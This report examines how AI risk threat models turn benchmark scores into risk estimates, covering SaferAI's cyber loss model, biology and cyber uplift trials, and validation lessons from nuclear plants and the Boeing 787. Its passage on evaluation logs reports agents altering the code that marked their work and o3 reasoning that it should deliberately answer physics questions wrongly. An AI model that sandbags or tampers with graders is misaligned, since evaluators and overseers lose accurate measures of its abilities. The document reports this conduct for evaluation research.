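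The legal framework also covers smaller harms, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A threat model that OpenAI built around thousands of deaths could leave out ways of causing these smaller harms. The legal framework includes harmful manipulation too, whereas OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework in 2025 because it did not meet the criteria. OpenAI is still developing a way to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, and thinks monitoring after release may address it better than testing beforehand.

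## Can a threat model turn a test score into an estimate of risk?

OpenAI's legal framework commits the company to estimating the probability and severity of most of its risks, but a test score gives neither. A model that solves 55 per cent of a set of hacking exercises does not have a 55 per cent chance of enabling an attack. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a survey of 210 benchmarks, recommends calling such results observed frequencies instead of probabilities. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the boundaries between levels.

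The European code of practice asks companies to model risks with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code does not define these methods and that experts have not agreed on what they are. SaferAI, a French non-profit, offers one detailed proposal in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). The method starts from a threat model, puts a number on every link, and uses test scores to adjust the numbers.

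### From a score to a sum of money

The method has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. Each combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. For cyberattacks this gives 560 combinations, which the researchers cut to a handful by asking which are common, realistic and likely to change with AI.
2. Break each scenario into parameters: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The chance of success usually has several parts, one for each step of the attack.
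3. Estimate every parameter for a world without AI, using past incidents, published statistics and expert review.
4. Select benchmarks as indicators. A benchmark must be relevant to the attack, respected by researchers, and hard enough that the best models still score well below the maximum.
5. Ask experts how each parameter would change if attackers had AI models of various abilities.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation. A computer draws a value for each parameter from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times to produce a spread of possible losses.

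The fifth step links the score to the risk through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining numerical estimates from experts when data are missing. For example, experts look at a benchmark task and estimate how likely it is that a criminal gang with full access to an AI model could write a particular type of malware if this were the hardest coding task the model could solve. They assume that the model solves this task more than nine times in ten, solves everything easier, and mostly fails at anything harder. For each parameter, they make estimates for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. Each estimate includes the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how confident they are that the range contains the true value. The experts then discuss their answers as a group and estimate again.

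An invented example shows how the parts fit together:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 20 | 25 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 5 | 8 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million |
| Expected loss per year | $2 million | $7.2 million |

The test showed which tasks the AI model can solve. Experts who knew the results estimated the 25, the 8, the 3 per cent and the $1.2 million, but no test measured any of these numbers. A hacking benchmark is most directly relevant to the chance of success, and if only that had changed, the expected loss would have risen to $3 million. The rest of the increase depends on how many people take up crime, how hard they work at it and how much they can extract from their victims. Errors also compound, so if each of the four estimates in the right-hand column were 25 per cent too high,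 the expected loss would be 2.4 times what it should be.

The bow-tie calculation can use a barrier's failure rate in tests directly, but in SaferAI's method someone must first judge what an AI model's success at a puzzle implies about a gang's success against a company.

### Nine models of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios. At one end, an amateur uses phishing emails to divert a company's invoice payments. At the other, a leading state's cyber unit steals missile designs. In between are data theft, the sale of stolen passwords, attacks that overwhelm a website with traffic, ransomware against small and large firms, and sabotage of small and large electricity networks. The steps of each attack come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' methods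 into 14 tactics.

The paper sets out one baseline in full, for ransomware against smaller firms. A gang of about ten people breaks in through an unpatched web application, copies the firm's files, encrypts the originals and demands money. Without AI, the estimate is

10 gangs × 200 attempts a year × 6.4% × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

The 6.4 per cent success rate is the product of the probabilities of nine steps, including 60 per cent for breaking in and 50 per cent for getting malicious code to run. The other figures are rougher. To estimate the number of gangs, the researchers started with about 700 criminals and groups that rent ransomware from its developers, then multiplied by a series of assumed fractions to get ten, with a plausible range of one to 40. Three calculations of the number of attempts gave 150, 350 and 400 a year, and the researchers settled on 200. They got the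 two higher figures by dividing a number of successes by an assumed success rate of about 10 per cent. If they had used the model's 6.4 per cent, those figures would have been about 550 and 625.

The AI estimates are based on two benchmarks: Cybench, which consists of capture-the-flag exercises, and BountyBench, which consists of real flaws for which software companies had paid rewards. Some of the parameters are only loosely related to the benchmark used to estimate them. For example, the paper uses Cybench to inform the chance that a victim pays the ransom, because its cryptography tasks might indicate the quality of the encryption, but acknowledges that neither benchmark is ideal for this. Many of the experts found it hard to generalise from the benchmarks to the parameters. They also pointed out that the main obstacle to joining a ransomware operation may not be technical. The LockBit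 group, for example, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin.

The researchers also had to convert the scores before using them, because the experts were asked about a model that solves every task up to some level of difficulty and none above it. On BountyBench, the best system solved five tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47 from easiest to hardest. The researchers added these ranks to get 113, and treated the system as if it had solved the 14 easiest tasks, whose ranks add up to 105. It had actually failed 12 of those 14 and solved three much harder tasks.

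Expected losses rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios with the AI of October 2025, and the increase was largest in amateur phishing. They rose further with a model that could reliably do every task in both benchmarks. No single parameter drove the increases, and AI did not clearly help weak attackers more than strong ones.

In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, the estimated risk fell. One explanation is that unreliable AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The other is that the fall is an artifact of the method rather than a real drop in risk. The baseline ranges were sometimes lopsided, and the new estimates were often narrower and more symmetrical, which lowered the average.

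### Human experts and simulated ones

The new estimates came mostly from an AI model. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists and nine agreed to take part, enough to cover only the ransomware model for smaller firms, which required 50 estimates from each of them. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to answer as five imaginary experts, such as a malware analyst and a specialist in network defence. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

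Where human and simulated experts estimated the same scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 per cent away. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70 per cent lower. As a result, the human experts predicted a much larger rise in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues accept that the results for the other scenarios may therefore be systematically too low.

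Neither group's estimates can serve as a standard for judging the other's. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less risk from a model that could solve harder tasks, even though it could also solve all the easier ones. One human expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. The humans also disagreed more about quantities as the tasks got harder, so their estimates varied most for the more capable models that a forecast is supposed to cover.

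The final ranges are very wide. For ransomware against smaller firms with the AI of October 2025, the simulated experts' answers imply a 90 per cent range from about $9 million to $1.7 billion a year, a factor of about 200. The paper advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers and considers them better suited to comparisons, such as which defences to strengthen first. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own cyber model, which uses its authors' own figures to divide $500 billion of annual losses among ten types of attack. It recommends replacing each figure with an estimate based on separate evidence, such as insurance claims or ransom records, so that critics can reject the estimates one at a time.

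### Two checks on the baseline

The ransomware model implies that each gang collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. Murray and colleagues assumed that all of the roughly 3,000 people in the trade collect as much per person as these gangs do, which gives a worldwide total of about $600 million. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, recorded $813 million in ransom payments for 2024.

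This is a good match for such a rough model, but it depends heavily on the assumption of equal earnings. Ransoms also make up only a fifth of the modelled damage; the rest is the victims' recovery costs. The comparison tests only the product of the parameters, since twice as many attempts with half the chance of success would give the same $600 million. It also describes the world without AI, so it doesn't support the step from a benchmark score to a higher risk.

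In the other check, which tested the reviewers, Murray and colleagues changed three of 12 estimates for one scenario, rewrote the reasons to match, and sent all 12 to a cybersecurity expert.

| Step | Original | Falsified | Reviewer's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | "probably a little high", perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | "a little high, too" |
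| Collecting the victim's files | 90% | 25% | Not likely to be a significant obstacle |

The expert objected to all three false estimates, and the paper concludes that its review process works as planned, at least for cyber risks. One reviewer and three estimates are far too little evidence for that conclusion. The reviewer knew that some values might be false, and two of the objections were mild. The paper does not give the comments on the nine genuine estimates, and a reviewer who objected to everything would also have caught all three false ones. Someone who tossed a coin for each estimate would have caught all three one time in eight. At best, the exercise shows that an expert can notice a large change to an estimate. It can't show that the original 50 per cent was right. The reviewer suggested 60 per cent, which would raise the success rate of the whole attack by a fifth.

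SaferAI proposes a harder test. One of its models predicts that each gang will launch substantially more ransomware attacks once AI systems master BountyBench, and the increase should be large enough for security companies to notice. The prediction is falsifiable, which counts in its favour. However, a failed prediction would be hard to interpret, because AI models and criminal habits change at the same time and SaferAI's models leave out any improvement in defences. The researchers also plan to publish predictions before trials in which people attempt hacking tasks with and without AI.

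### Looking for the expensive steps

Google DeepMind's researchers instead asked which steps in the same kind of attack take the most resources. According to Murray and colleagues, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) drew on more than 12,000 real cases of AI use in cyberattacks to choose representative attacks, and divided each into stages. They then asked experts to identify the bottlenecks, defined as steps that take at least 10 per cent of the attack's total resources, and measured how much AI reduced the resources needed for those steps.

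Suppose an attack costs $100,000, of which finding a flaw takes $40,000 and writing a convincing email takes $2,000. An AI model that halves the cost of finding flaws saves the attacker $20,000. One that writes the email for free saves $2,000, however well it writes. The approach therefore gives evaluators a reason to test a model's ability to find flaws before its ability to write emails, and that reason does not depend on a guess about the number of criminals.

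To estimate losses from a cost saving, an analyst would still have to know how many more attacks people launch when attacks become cheaper, which is again a question about criminals' behaviour. The 10 per cent rule also depends on how the analyst divides the attack into steps. An attack with 20 steps that each take 5 per cent of the cost has no bottlenecks, although an AI model that made every step cheaper would matter a great deal. SaferAI chose probabilities because costs mix money, time and knowledge, which are hard to convert into one another, but it regards the two approaches as complementary.

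### A survey about epidemics

Experts can also skip the steps and estimate the final risk directly. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists and 22 people with strong forecasting records to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3 per cent a year, and 1.5 per cent if an AI model matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

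Most of the specialists expected that to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by the time the survey came out in July 2025.

The fivefold increase was conditional on a model reaching the score, whenever that happened, so this mistake about timing does not refute it. But the mistake makes the increase harder to interpret, because specialists who expected the score in the 2030s may have imagined a model with other abilities from that decade, such as planning a long project without help. If so, they were partly estimating the risk from those abilities, and a model that reached the score early might be less dangerous than their answer implies. SaferAI's question has the same weakness, since it encourages experts to infer a model's broader abilities from the hardest task it can solve.

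The epidemic record will not soon show whether the annual risk is 0.3 or 1.5 per cent, because a decade without such an epidemic is likely at either rate. The chance is 97 per cent at the lower rate and 86 per cent at the higher.

### When the parameters move together

SaferAI's models allow for some dependence between the steps of an attack. The experts estimate each step's chance of success assuming the previous one succeeded, so multiplying these estimates is valid even if the steps are related, provided the experts do make this assumption. However, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more people will probably attempt an attack if it becomes more likely to succeed, and that their models do not include this connection between the larger parameters.

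In the invented example, suppose it is equally likely that AI helps a great deal, so that 40 attackers succeed 5 per cent of the time, or that it hardly helps, and ten attackers succeed 1 per cent of the time. The averages are still 25 attackers and 3 per cent, but the expected loss rises from $7.2 million to about $10 million because the high values occur together. The simulation captures part of this effect by taking all its values from one expert at a time, so an expert who expects AI to help everywhere contributes high numbers throughout.

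An inaccurate test is a more serious common cause. If evaluators fail to bring out a model's full ability, or the model deliberately underperforms, every parameter that depends on the score will be too low. SaferAI expects this possibility to outweigh any other parameter once its risk models include it.

### When the benchmark runs out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. The risk estimate then stops rising too, because the experts did not estimate what would follow from solving tasks harder than the hardest one in the benchmark. A model that barely completes the benchmark therefore gets the same estimate as one that could do far more.

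SaferAI therefore accepts only unsaturated benchmarks, but these soon become saturated. In the October 2025 estimates, the best scores were 55 per cent on Cybench and 12.5 per cent on BountyBench. Less than a year later, Astra had its perfect score on a different hacking benchmark. Replacing a saturated benchmark requires asking the experts new questions, and a single scenario can take them up to a month of part-time work. The scores can also be out of date from the start. The BountyBench leaderboard lacked the newest models when SaferAI used it, so the paper probably understated what AI could already do.

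### Finer steps and missing paths

Dividing an attack into smaller steps makes each one easier to estimate and to match with a benchmark, but it also makes the model more likely to leave something out. Suppose an expert estimates that a state's hackers would get into a network 60 per cent of the time. When asked about particular routes, the same expert gives 30 per cent for a deceptive email and 30 per cent for a software flaw. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 51 per cent. The missing nine points come from other routes, such as bribed employees and stolen laptops, that the expert had vaguely in mind when answering the broader question.

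Extra steps can also lower the estimate because the models treat each step as either succeeding or failing, and any failure ends the attack. Ten steps that each succeed 90 per cent of the time give the whole attack a 35 per cent chance. Real attackers can often manage with partial success. The reviewer in the falsification exercise said that a gang that gets about 60 per cent of the files it wanted often has enough for extortion.

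SaferAI tries to limit both errors by leaving out steps that an attack does not need, and by not dividing a step when there are data on its outcome but not on how attackers achieve it. The standard mathematics also allows a partial remedy, a "leak" term that assigns a probability to success by unmodelled routes. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this term is important but set it to zero for simplicity, so their calculations give attacks by those routes no chance of success.

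## Do the links in AI threat models hold when they are tested?

Researchers can test some links in a threat model one at a time, usually with an uplift trial, though they can't start an epidemic to test the whole model. In an uplift trial, they choose a safe proxy task, give some volunteers an AI model and the rest only the internet, and compare how well the two groups do. If they assign volunteers at random, the groups should otherwise be similar, so a large difference is probably due to the AI.

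One link in the biological threat models is between what an AI model knows and what a beginner can do with its help. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models. That knowledge makes o3 dangerous in a beginner's hands only if its answers help the beginner do better laboratory work.

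### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience, and four in five were undergraduates. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Each participant worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told participants what each task had to achieve, but not how to do it or which materials to use.

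All participants first had four hours of training in using AI models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main outcome was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Hong and colleagues had registered it in advance, so they could not choose a more striking one afterwards.

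Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Nine completions are too few for a precise comparison, so Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pools results from all five tasks and allows for differences in task difficulty and people's skill.

| Outcome | Success rate with AI ÷ without AI | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
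| All three core tasks, simple count | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| All three core tasks, pooled model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task of this kind, pooled model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

In the pooled model, AI makes success at a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, and there is an 86 per cent chance that it helps at all. Hong and colleagues added this analysis because so few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than their registered outcome.

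The AI group did get further through the work. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of them a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed the step. (Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the count as 16 of 17.) This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who never starts a task also misses all its later steps, so a single early advantage is counted many times. A separate analysis of how far each person got in each task put the probability that AI helped at between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task.

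The clearest gain was in growing cells, which 69 per cent of the AI group managed, compared with 55 per cent of the others. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner, which was a statistically significant difference.

### What nine completions can rule out

Active Site had expected many more participants to finish. When it chose the size of the trial, it assumed that about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group would do so, while specialists and experienced forecasters in a survey predicted 12 and 27 per cent. With so few completions, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting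 it.

With four completions in 77, the true rate for people like these using these models is unlikely to be above about 13 per cent, less than half of what the forecasters expected. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models could not make most beginners competent within eight weeks. However, it would probably have missed a doubling of the success rate, so it does little to show that the models made no difference. Such an increase matters in a threat model with many potential attackers, because doubling each one's small chance of success doubles the expected number of successes.

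In some ways, participants had easier conditions than an attacker would, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine them into one continuous project. But the work was also made harder by rules against asking another person for help, studying at home or continuing after the eighth week. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

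The models are also dated now. Participants had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks of the study, and they used nothing newer than Claude Opus 4.1, which they received four days before the end.

### Why good answers did not become good laboratory work

AI helped beginners much more when the work was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult questions and programming tasks from eight biology benchmarks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices got about 5 per cent right with the internet alone and more than 17 per cent with AI models of roughly the same generation as those Active Site used.

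Accuracy rose a little more than threefold. The paper's figure of "4.16× more accurate" (interval 2.63 to 6.87) is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The odds ratio for growing cells in Active Site's trial, the task in which AI helped most clearly, was about 1.8.

The two studies differ in design as well as setting, so their ratios should be compared only roughly. Zhang and colleagues assigned 47 people with technical backgrounds to one condition each, but the other ten switched between AI and no AI from task to task in a fixed pattern, so AI access was not randomized for every task. Still, we would expect a gap in this direction if AI improves people's answers more easily than their laboratory work.

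Even in computer-based tests, novices did not get the full benefit of the AI models' ability. In one molecular biology test, the models scored 49 per cent working alone, while novices who could use them scored 25 per cent. In a long virology task, novices with AI did no better than those without. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given everyone the main scientific paper on the subject, which left less for an AI model to add.

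One likely obstacle in the laboratory was tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot easily get from text. Both of Active Site's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a procedure looks like. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less confident that the models were useful, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

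But some of the AI's advice was wrong. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a joint analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. It looked closely at one task in which participants first had to choose materials from a list, a decision they could make entirely on a computer.

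| Stage of the task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

The original analysis counted 56 people as choosing correctly because they had requested the right materials, but many of them had requested several kinds and then used the wrong ones. Of the 29 people who started the practical work with a sound plan, 12 (41 per cent) succeeded, compared with a success rate of 21 per cent based on the original count. If all 60 people had started with a sound plan and succeeded at the 41 per cent rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose well may also have been more careful in the laboratory. The recount helps to explain why this was the only task that the AI group finished less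 often than the internet group.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts. Better models may change little until they can teach practical skill, if that is the main obstacle, whereas the link could become stronger with each new model if the main obstacle is bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered, and expect that future trials could find more uplift. The 1.4-fold estimate therefore applies to a particular generation of models and should not be used as a constant in a threat model.

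The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also measured large effects of AI on written work. Non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for a difficult virology procedure with AI as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that protocols written by AI have proved feasible in a laboratory, but this doesn't show how often a beginner could carry one out.

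Transformer also quotes the institute's finding that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with an AI model. Active Site's trial shows why such a statement needs a comparison group. Four novices in the trial completed the core tasks with AI, but five others completed them without it.

### Later trials

The AI Security Institute commissioned a similar trial for cyberattacks, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave 157 people three exercises, each simulating an attack from start to finish. Half of the participants could use AI models, including o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

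Almost nobody completed the harder exercises, with or without AI, so this trial had the same weakness as Active Site's. On the easiest exercise, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical experience. Most estimates for complete attacks were not statistically significant. AI helped novices most with the first questions of each exercise, and Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue. Active Site's AI group also began more of its tasks.

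The models refused to answer some questions from half of the people who had AI, and 40 per cent of those people needed at least three follow-ups. Aguirre and colleagues therefore measured the effect of AI models together with their safeguards, whereas Active Site had removed the filters. A threat model needs both measurements, because an attacker may have to use a public model with its safeguards or may obtain one without them.

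In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is relevant to threat models in which AI speeds up its own development. However, both groups had AI, so the study measured only how much more the newer model helped than the older one.

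The design avoids the problem that spoiled the other two trials. Participants can speed up a program by a little or a lot, so everyone's work contributes to the comparison, even if nobody reaches a difficult goal. Biologists could also score partial progress, as Hong and colleagues did with their 22 steps, but they would have to choose the score in advance and show that an early step is useful to an attacker who never finishes.

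Anthropic has also run biology trials on newer models. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's test results, lists one uplift trial on a virology protocol and another on a catastrophic scenario. For its later model Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Unlike Active Site's undergraduates, such attackers may need help with only one difficult step, and they can recognise bad advice more easily.

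No laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared yet. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described uplift studies with more advanced models as future work.

### From a score to an ability

An uplift trial shows what people achieve with an AI model, but companies often have only the model's test score. To use that score, they must first assume that it reflects the model's ability. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined this assumption by reading hundreds of logs, which are records of what an AI agent did during a test. They then compared their findings with reports from organisations that test AI models.

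Some scores were too high because agents had found the answers to hacking exercises in online blogs or altered the code that marked their work. Other scores were too low. On some benchmarks, errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failures, and supplying a missing tool often raised performance by over 10 per cent. Testers underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16 per cent on one benchmark because of a marking error, and Claude Opus 4.5 by 17 per cent on another because a marking rule was too strict. Testers have also counted refusals as failures, although a model that declines a task may be able to do it.

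Kirgis and colleagues also studied a benchmark in which agents act as customer service staff for an airline. They measured the share of tasks that an agent completes in all five attempts. Because some tasks contained errors or were ambiguous, the published method had understated the agents' performance on this measure by nearly 50 per cent.

For a dangerous ability, a score that is too low is worse than one that is too high, because a company may conclude that its model is below a threshold it has already crossed. The examples show that scoring errors happen, but they come from selected tests and don't give an error rate for benchmarks in general. Such errors are also fairly easy to find, since an evaluator who has kept the logs can look for broken tools, leaked answers and refusals without rerunning the whole test.

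Logs are less reliable protection against a model that hides its ability. In one case that Kirgis and colleagues cite, o3 reasoned that it would be penalized for doing too well on physics questions, so it should deliberately answer incorrectly. The evaluators could see this because the log included the reasoning. Recent models often suspect that they are being tested, so an evaluator has to consider whether a low score reflects a model's ability or deliberate underperformance.

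Accurate scores can also stop being useful. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative. Recent models have improved mainly on difficult tasks that are "theorized to be relevant to real-world risks". That relevance is a theory, and a model's progress on those tasks can't show whether they matter in a laboratory.

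### Where the experiments stop

The table lists the links that researchers have tested directly, and the models and people they used.

| Link | Models | People | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a score to an ability | Several, including Claude Opus 4.5 | None | Kirgis and colleagues |
| From AI access to better written answers | Mostly mid-2025 | 57 novices | Zhang and colleagues |
| From AI access to laboratory success | Mid-2025 | 153 novices | Hong and colleagues |
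| From AI access to a complete simulated cyberattack | 2025 | 157 people, from novices to technical staff | Aguirre and colleagues |
| From a newer model to faster AI research | Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 | Participants in a pilot | METR |

These studies leave important cases untested. None put experienced biologists in a laboratory with AI or let beginners work as a team. Active Site left out obtaining materials, and did not test whether people who could do each task separately could also complete the whole project. Researchers could study most of these cases with harmless substitutes, but it would take more money and time than an eight-week trial. With completion rates as low as Active Site's, a trial would need several times as many people to reliably detect a doubling of the completion rate.

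The trials also provide little evidence about an AI system that causes harm by itself, because there is no person whose performance could be compared with and without AI. Better logs can strengthen the link from scores to abilities, which is only the first link in the threat model.

Uplift trials cannot test some other links. Criminals already use AI in real cyberattacks, but a laboratory trial with volunteers cannot show how many people want to start an epidemic, or whether someone who gained the necessary skills would go through with it. For those steps, analysts again depend on expert judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters expected a human-caused outbreak to be about twice as likely if a repeat of Active Site's trial found a fivefold uplift. A larger trial could measure the uplift,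 but it could not test the forecast that an outbreak would be twice as likely.

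## How can a whole accident model be checked before the accident?

Uplift trials test single links in the model, and nuclear precursor counts test the early steps of an accident. Neither can show that the whole model describes the risk correctly, because an analyst can get every failure rate right and still leave out the most important path to an accident.

Checking a model against the accident record takes too long. *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) examines quantitative risk assessment, which estimates the risk of an accident in numbers. It gives the example of a plant that runs for 40 years and is predicted to have one accident in a million years. If the prediction is right, the plant has a 99.996 per cent chance of never having the accident. If the true rate is a thousand times higher, the chance is still 96 per cent, so 40 years without an accident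 would be almost no evidence of which rate is correct.

Before an accident, analysts have to check the whole model indirectly. *Validation of Dynamic Risk Analysis Supporting Integrated Operations Across Systems* (2019) takes three checks from earlier work by Jouko Suokas: comparison with operating experience, a parallel analysis of the same installation, and peer review. Another option is a blind test, in which analysts try to find an accident that only the organisers know about. *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis* (Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers, 2017) reports that several industries use such analysis widely, but that academics have done much less research on whether it is valid.

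### Comparing the model with experience

The 2019 paper tries the three checks on the "risk barometer", a method from the oil and gas industry that turns indicators into a running estimate of risk. Its users start from a bow-tie diagram and score the indicators for each barrier on a common scale, such as 1 to 6. They add the weighted scores and convert the total into a probability that the barrier will fail. New readings change that probability and therefore the estimated risk.

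To compare the method with experience, the researchers search accident databases for events at similar installations and check whether the method would have identified their causes. This can expose a systematic gap, such as a method that finds equipment failures but misses human errors. It can also add causes that one plant has never experienced but another has. For example, an analysis of Fukushima could have drawn on the flood at Blayais. The comparison cannot reveal a kind of accident that has never happened anywhere, and new technologies have few past accidents to use.

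Experience can also test a model's numbers, although it refutes them much more easily than it confirms them. Boeing used a fault tree to estimate that the 787's batteries would short-circuit once in 10 million flight hours, according to AIN's *Boeing, FAA Describe 787 Battery Certification Process* (2013). The American investigators' report, NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), describes how maintenance staff saw smoke and flames coming from a battery in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston in January 2013. A battery in another 787 also began to smoke. The fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours in total, according to the news site Quartz, so its batteries had failed almost 400 times as often as expected.

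If Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of two or more failures in 52,000 hours would have been about 1 in 74,000, so two failures were enough to reject it. But no failures in that time would not have confirmed it, because confirming it at 95 per cent confidence would have taken about 30 million hours without a failure.

Before the aircraft entered service, Boeing's estimate drew on experience with other types of batteries and on the record of the manufacturer, GS Yuasa, which had 14,000 lithium-ion cells with millions of operating hours. But past performance is a good guide only if the conditions are similar. The Japan Transport Safety Board criticised testing that did not reproduce the battery's configuration in the aircraft, and suggested that the standards for such batteries may not deal properly with the electrical environment.

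The model also omitted a causal path. AIN's *NTSB Cites Deficient Safety Assessment by Boeing in 787 Fire* (2014) reports that Boeing assumed a short circuit in one cell would make only that cell release gas and would not start a fire. The Boston fire began with a short circuit in one of the battery's eight cells. The Japan Transport Safety Board found that the fault tree it received did not assess the risk of heat spreading through the battery. A more accurate failure rate for single cells would not have corrected that omission. AIN quotes Boeing's Mike Sinnett as acknowledging that the model was incomplete: "we can't account for every single possible method of short-circuit".

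### Giving several teams the same plant

A parallel analysis, in which different people apply the same method to the same system, can show that the method is inaccurate before an accident happens. Rae and colleagues point out that an accurate method must be reliable, meaning that different people get similar answers with it. If their answers are far apart, most of them must be wrong.

In a series of benchmark exercises, several teams received the same data about a reference plant, chose their own methods, and estimated how likely it was that a gas release would kill civilians. Rae and colleagues report that the estimates commonly differed by more than a factor of 1,000, and some by as much as a factor of a million.

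Suppose one team expects a fatal release once in 1,000 years and another expects one once in a million years. Their estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, so whatever the true rate is, at least one team is wrong by a factor of about 32 (the square root of 1,000) or more. If the estimates differed by a factor of a million, at least one team would be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more.

Decisions often require much smaller errors. An American study of five nuclear reactors compared the risk of an early death with a target of five in a million per reactor-year. For two of the reactors, the estimate was a tenth of the target, so if it was more than ten times too low, the true risk exceeded the target. The benchmark exercises were not about reactors and do not show how accurate that study was, but a method whose estimates varied as widely as theirs could not support such a comparison.

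Rae and colleagues conclude that risk assessment does not deliver an accurate figure for total risk, and they found no study that contradicts the exercises. However, part of the spread reflects the teams' freedom to choose their methods. A regulator who prescribed a single method might get closer agreement, but the agreed figure could still be wrong.

The same paper separates this strong claim from two weaker ones. The first is that putting numbers on risk makes systems safer at a reasonable cost, even if the total is wrong, for example by showing engineers which scenarios to work on first. Rae and colleagues consider this plausible but untested. The second is only that the exercise has some benefit, which they accept but consider a poor defence of such an expensive technique.

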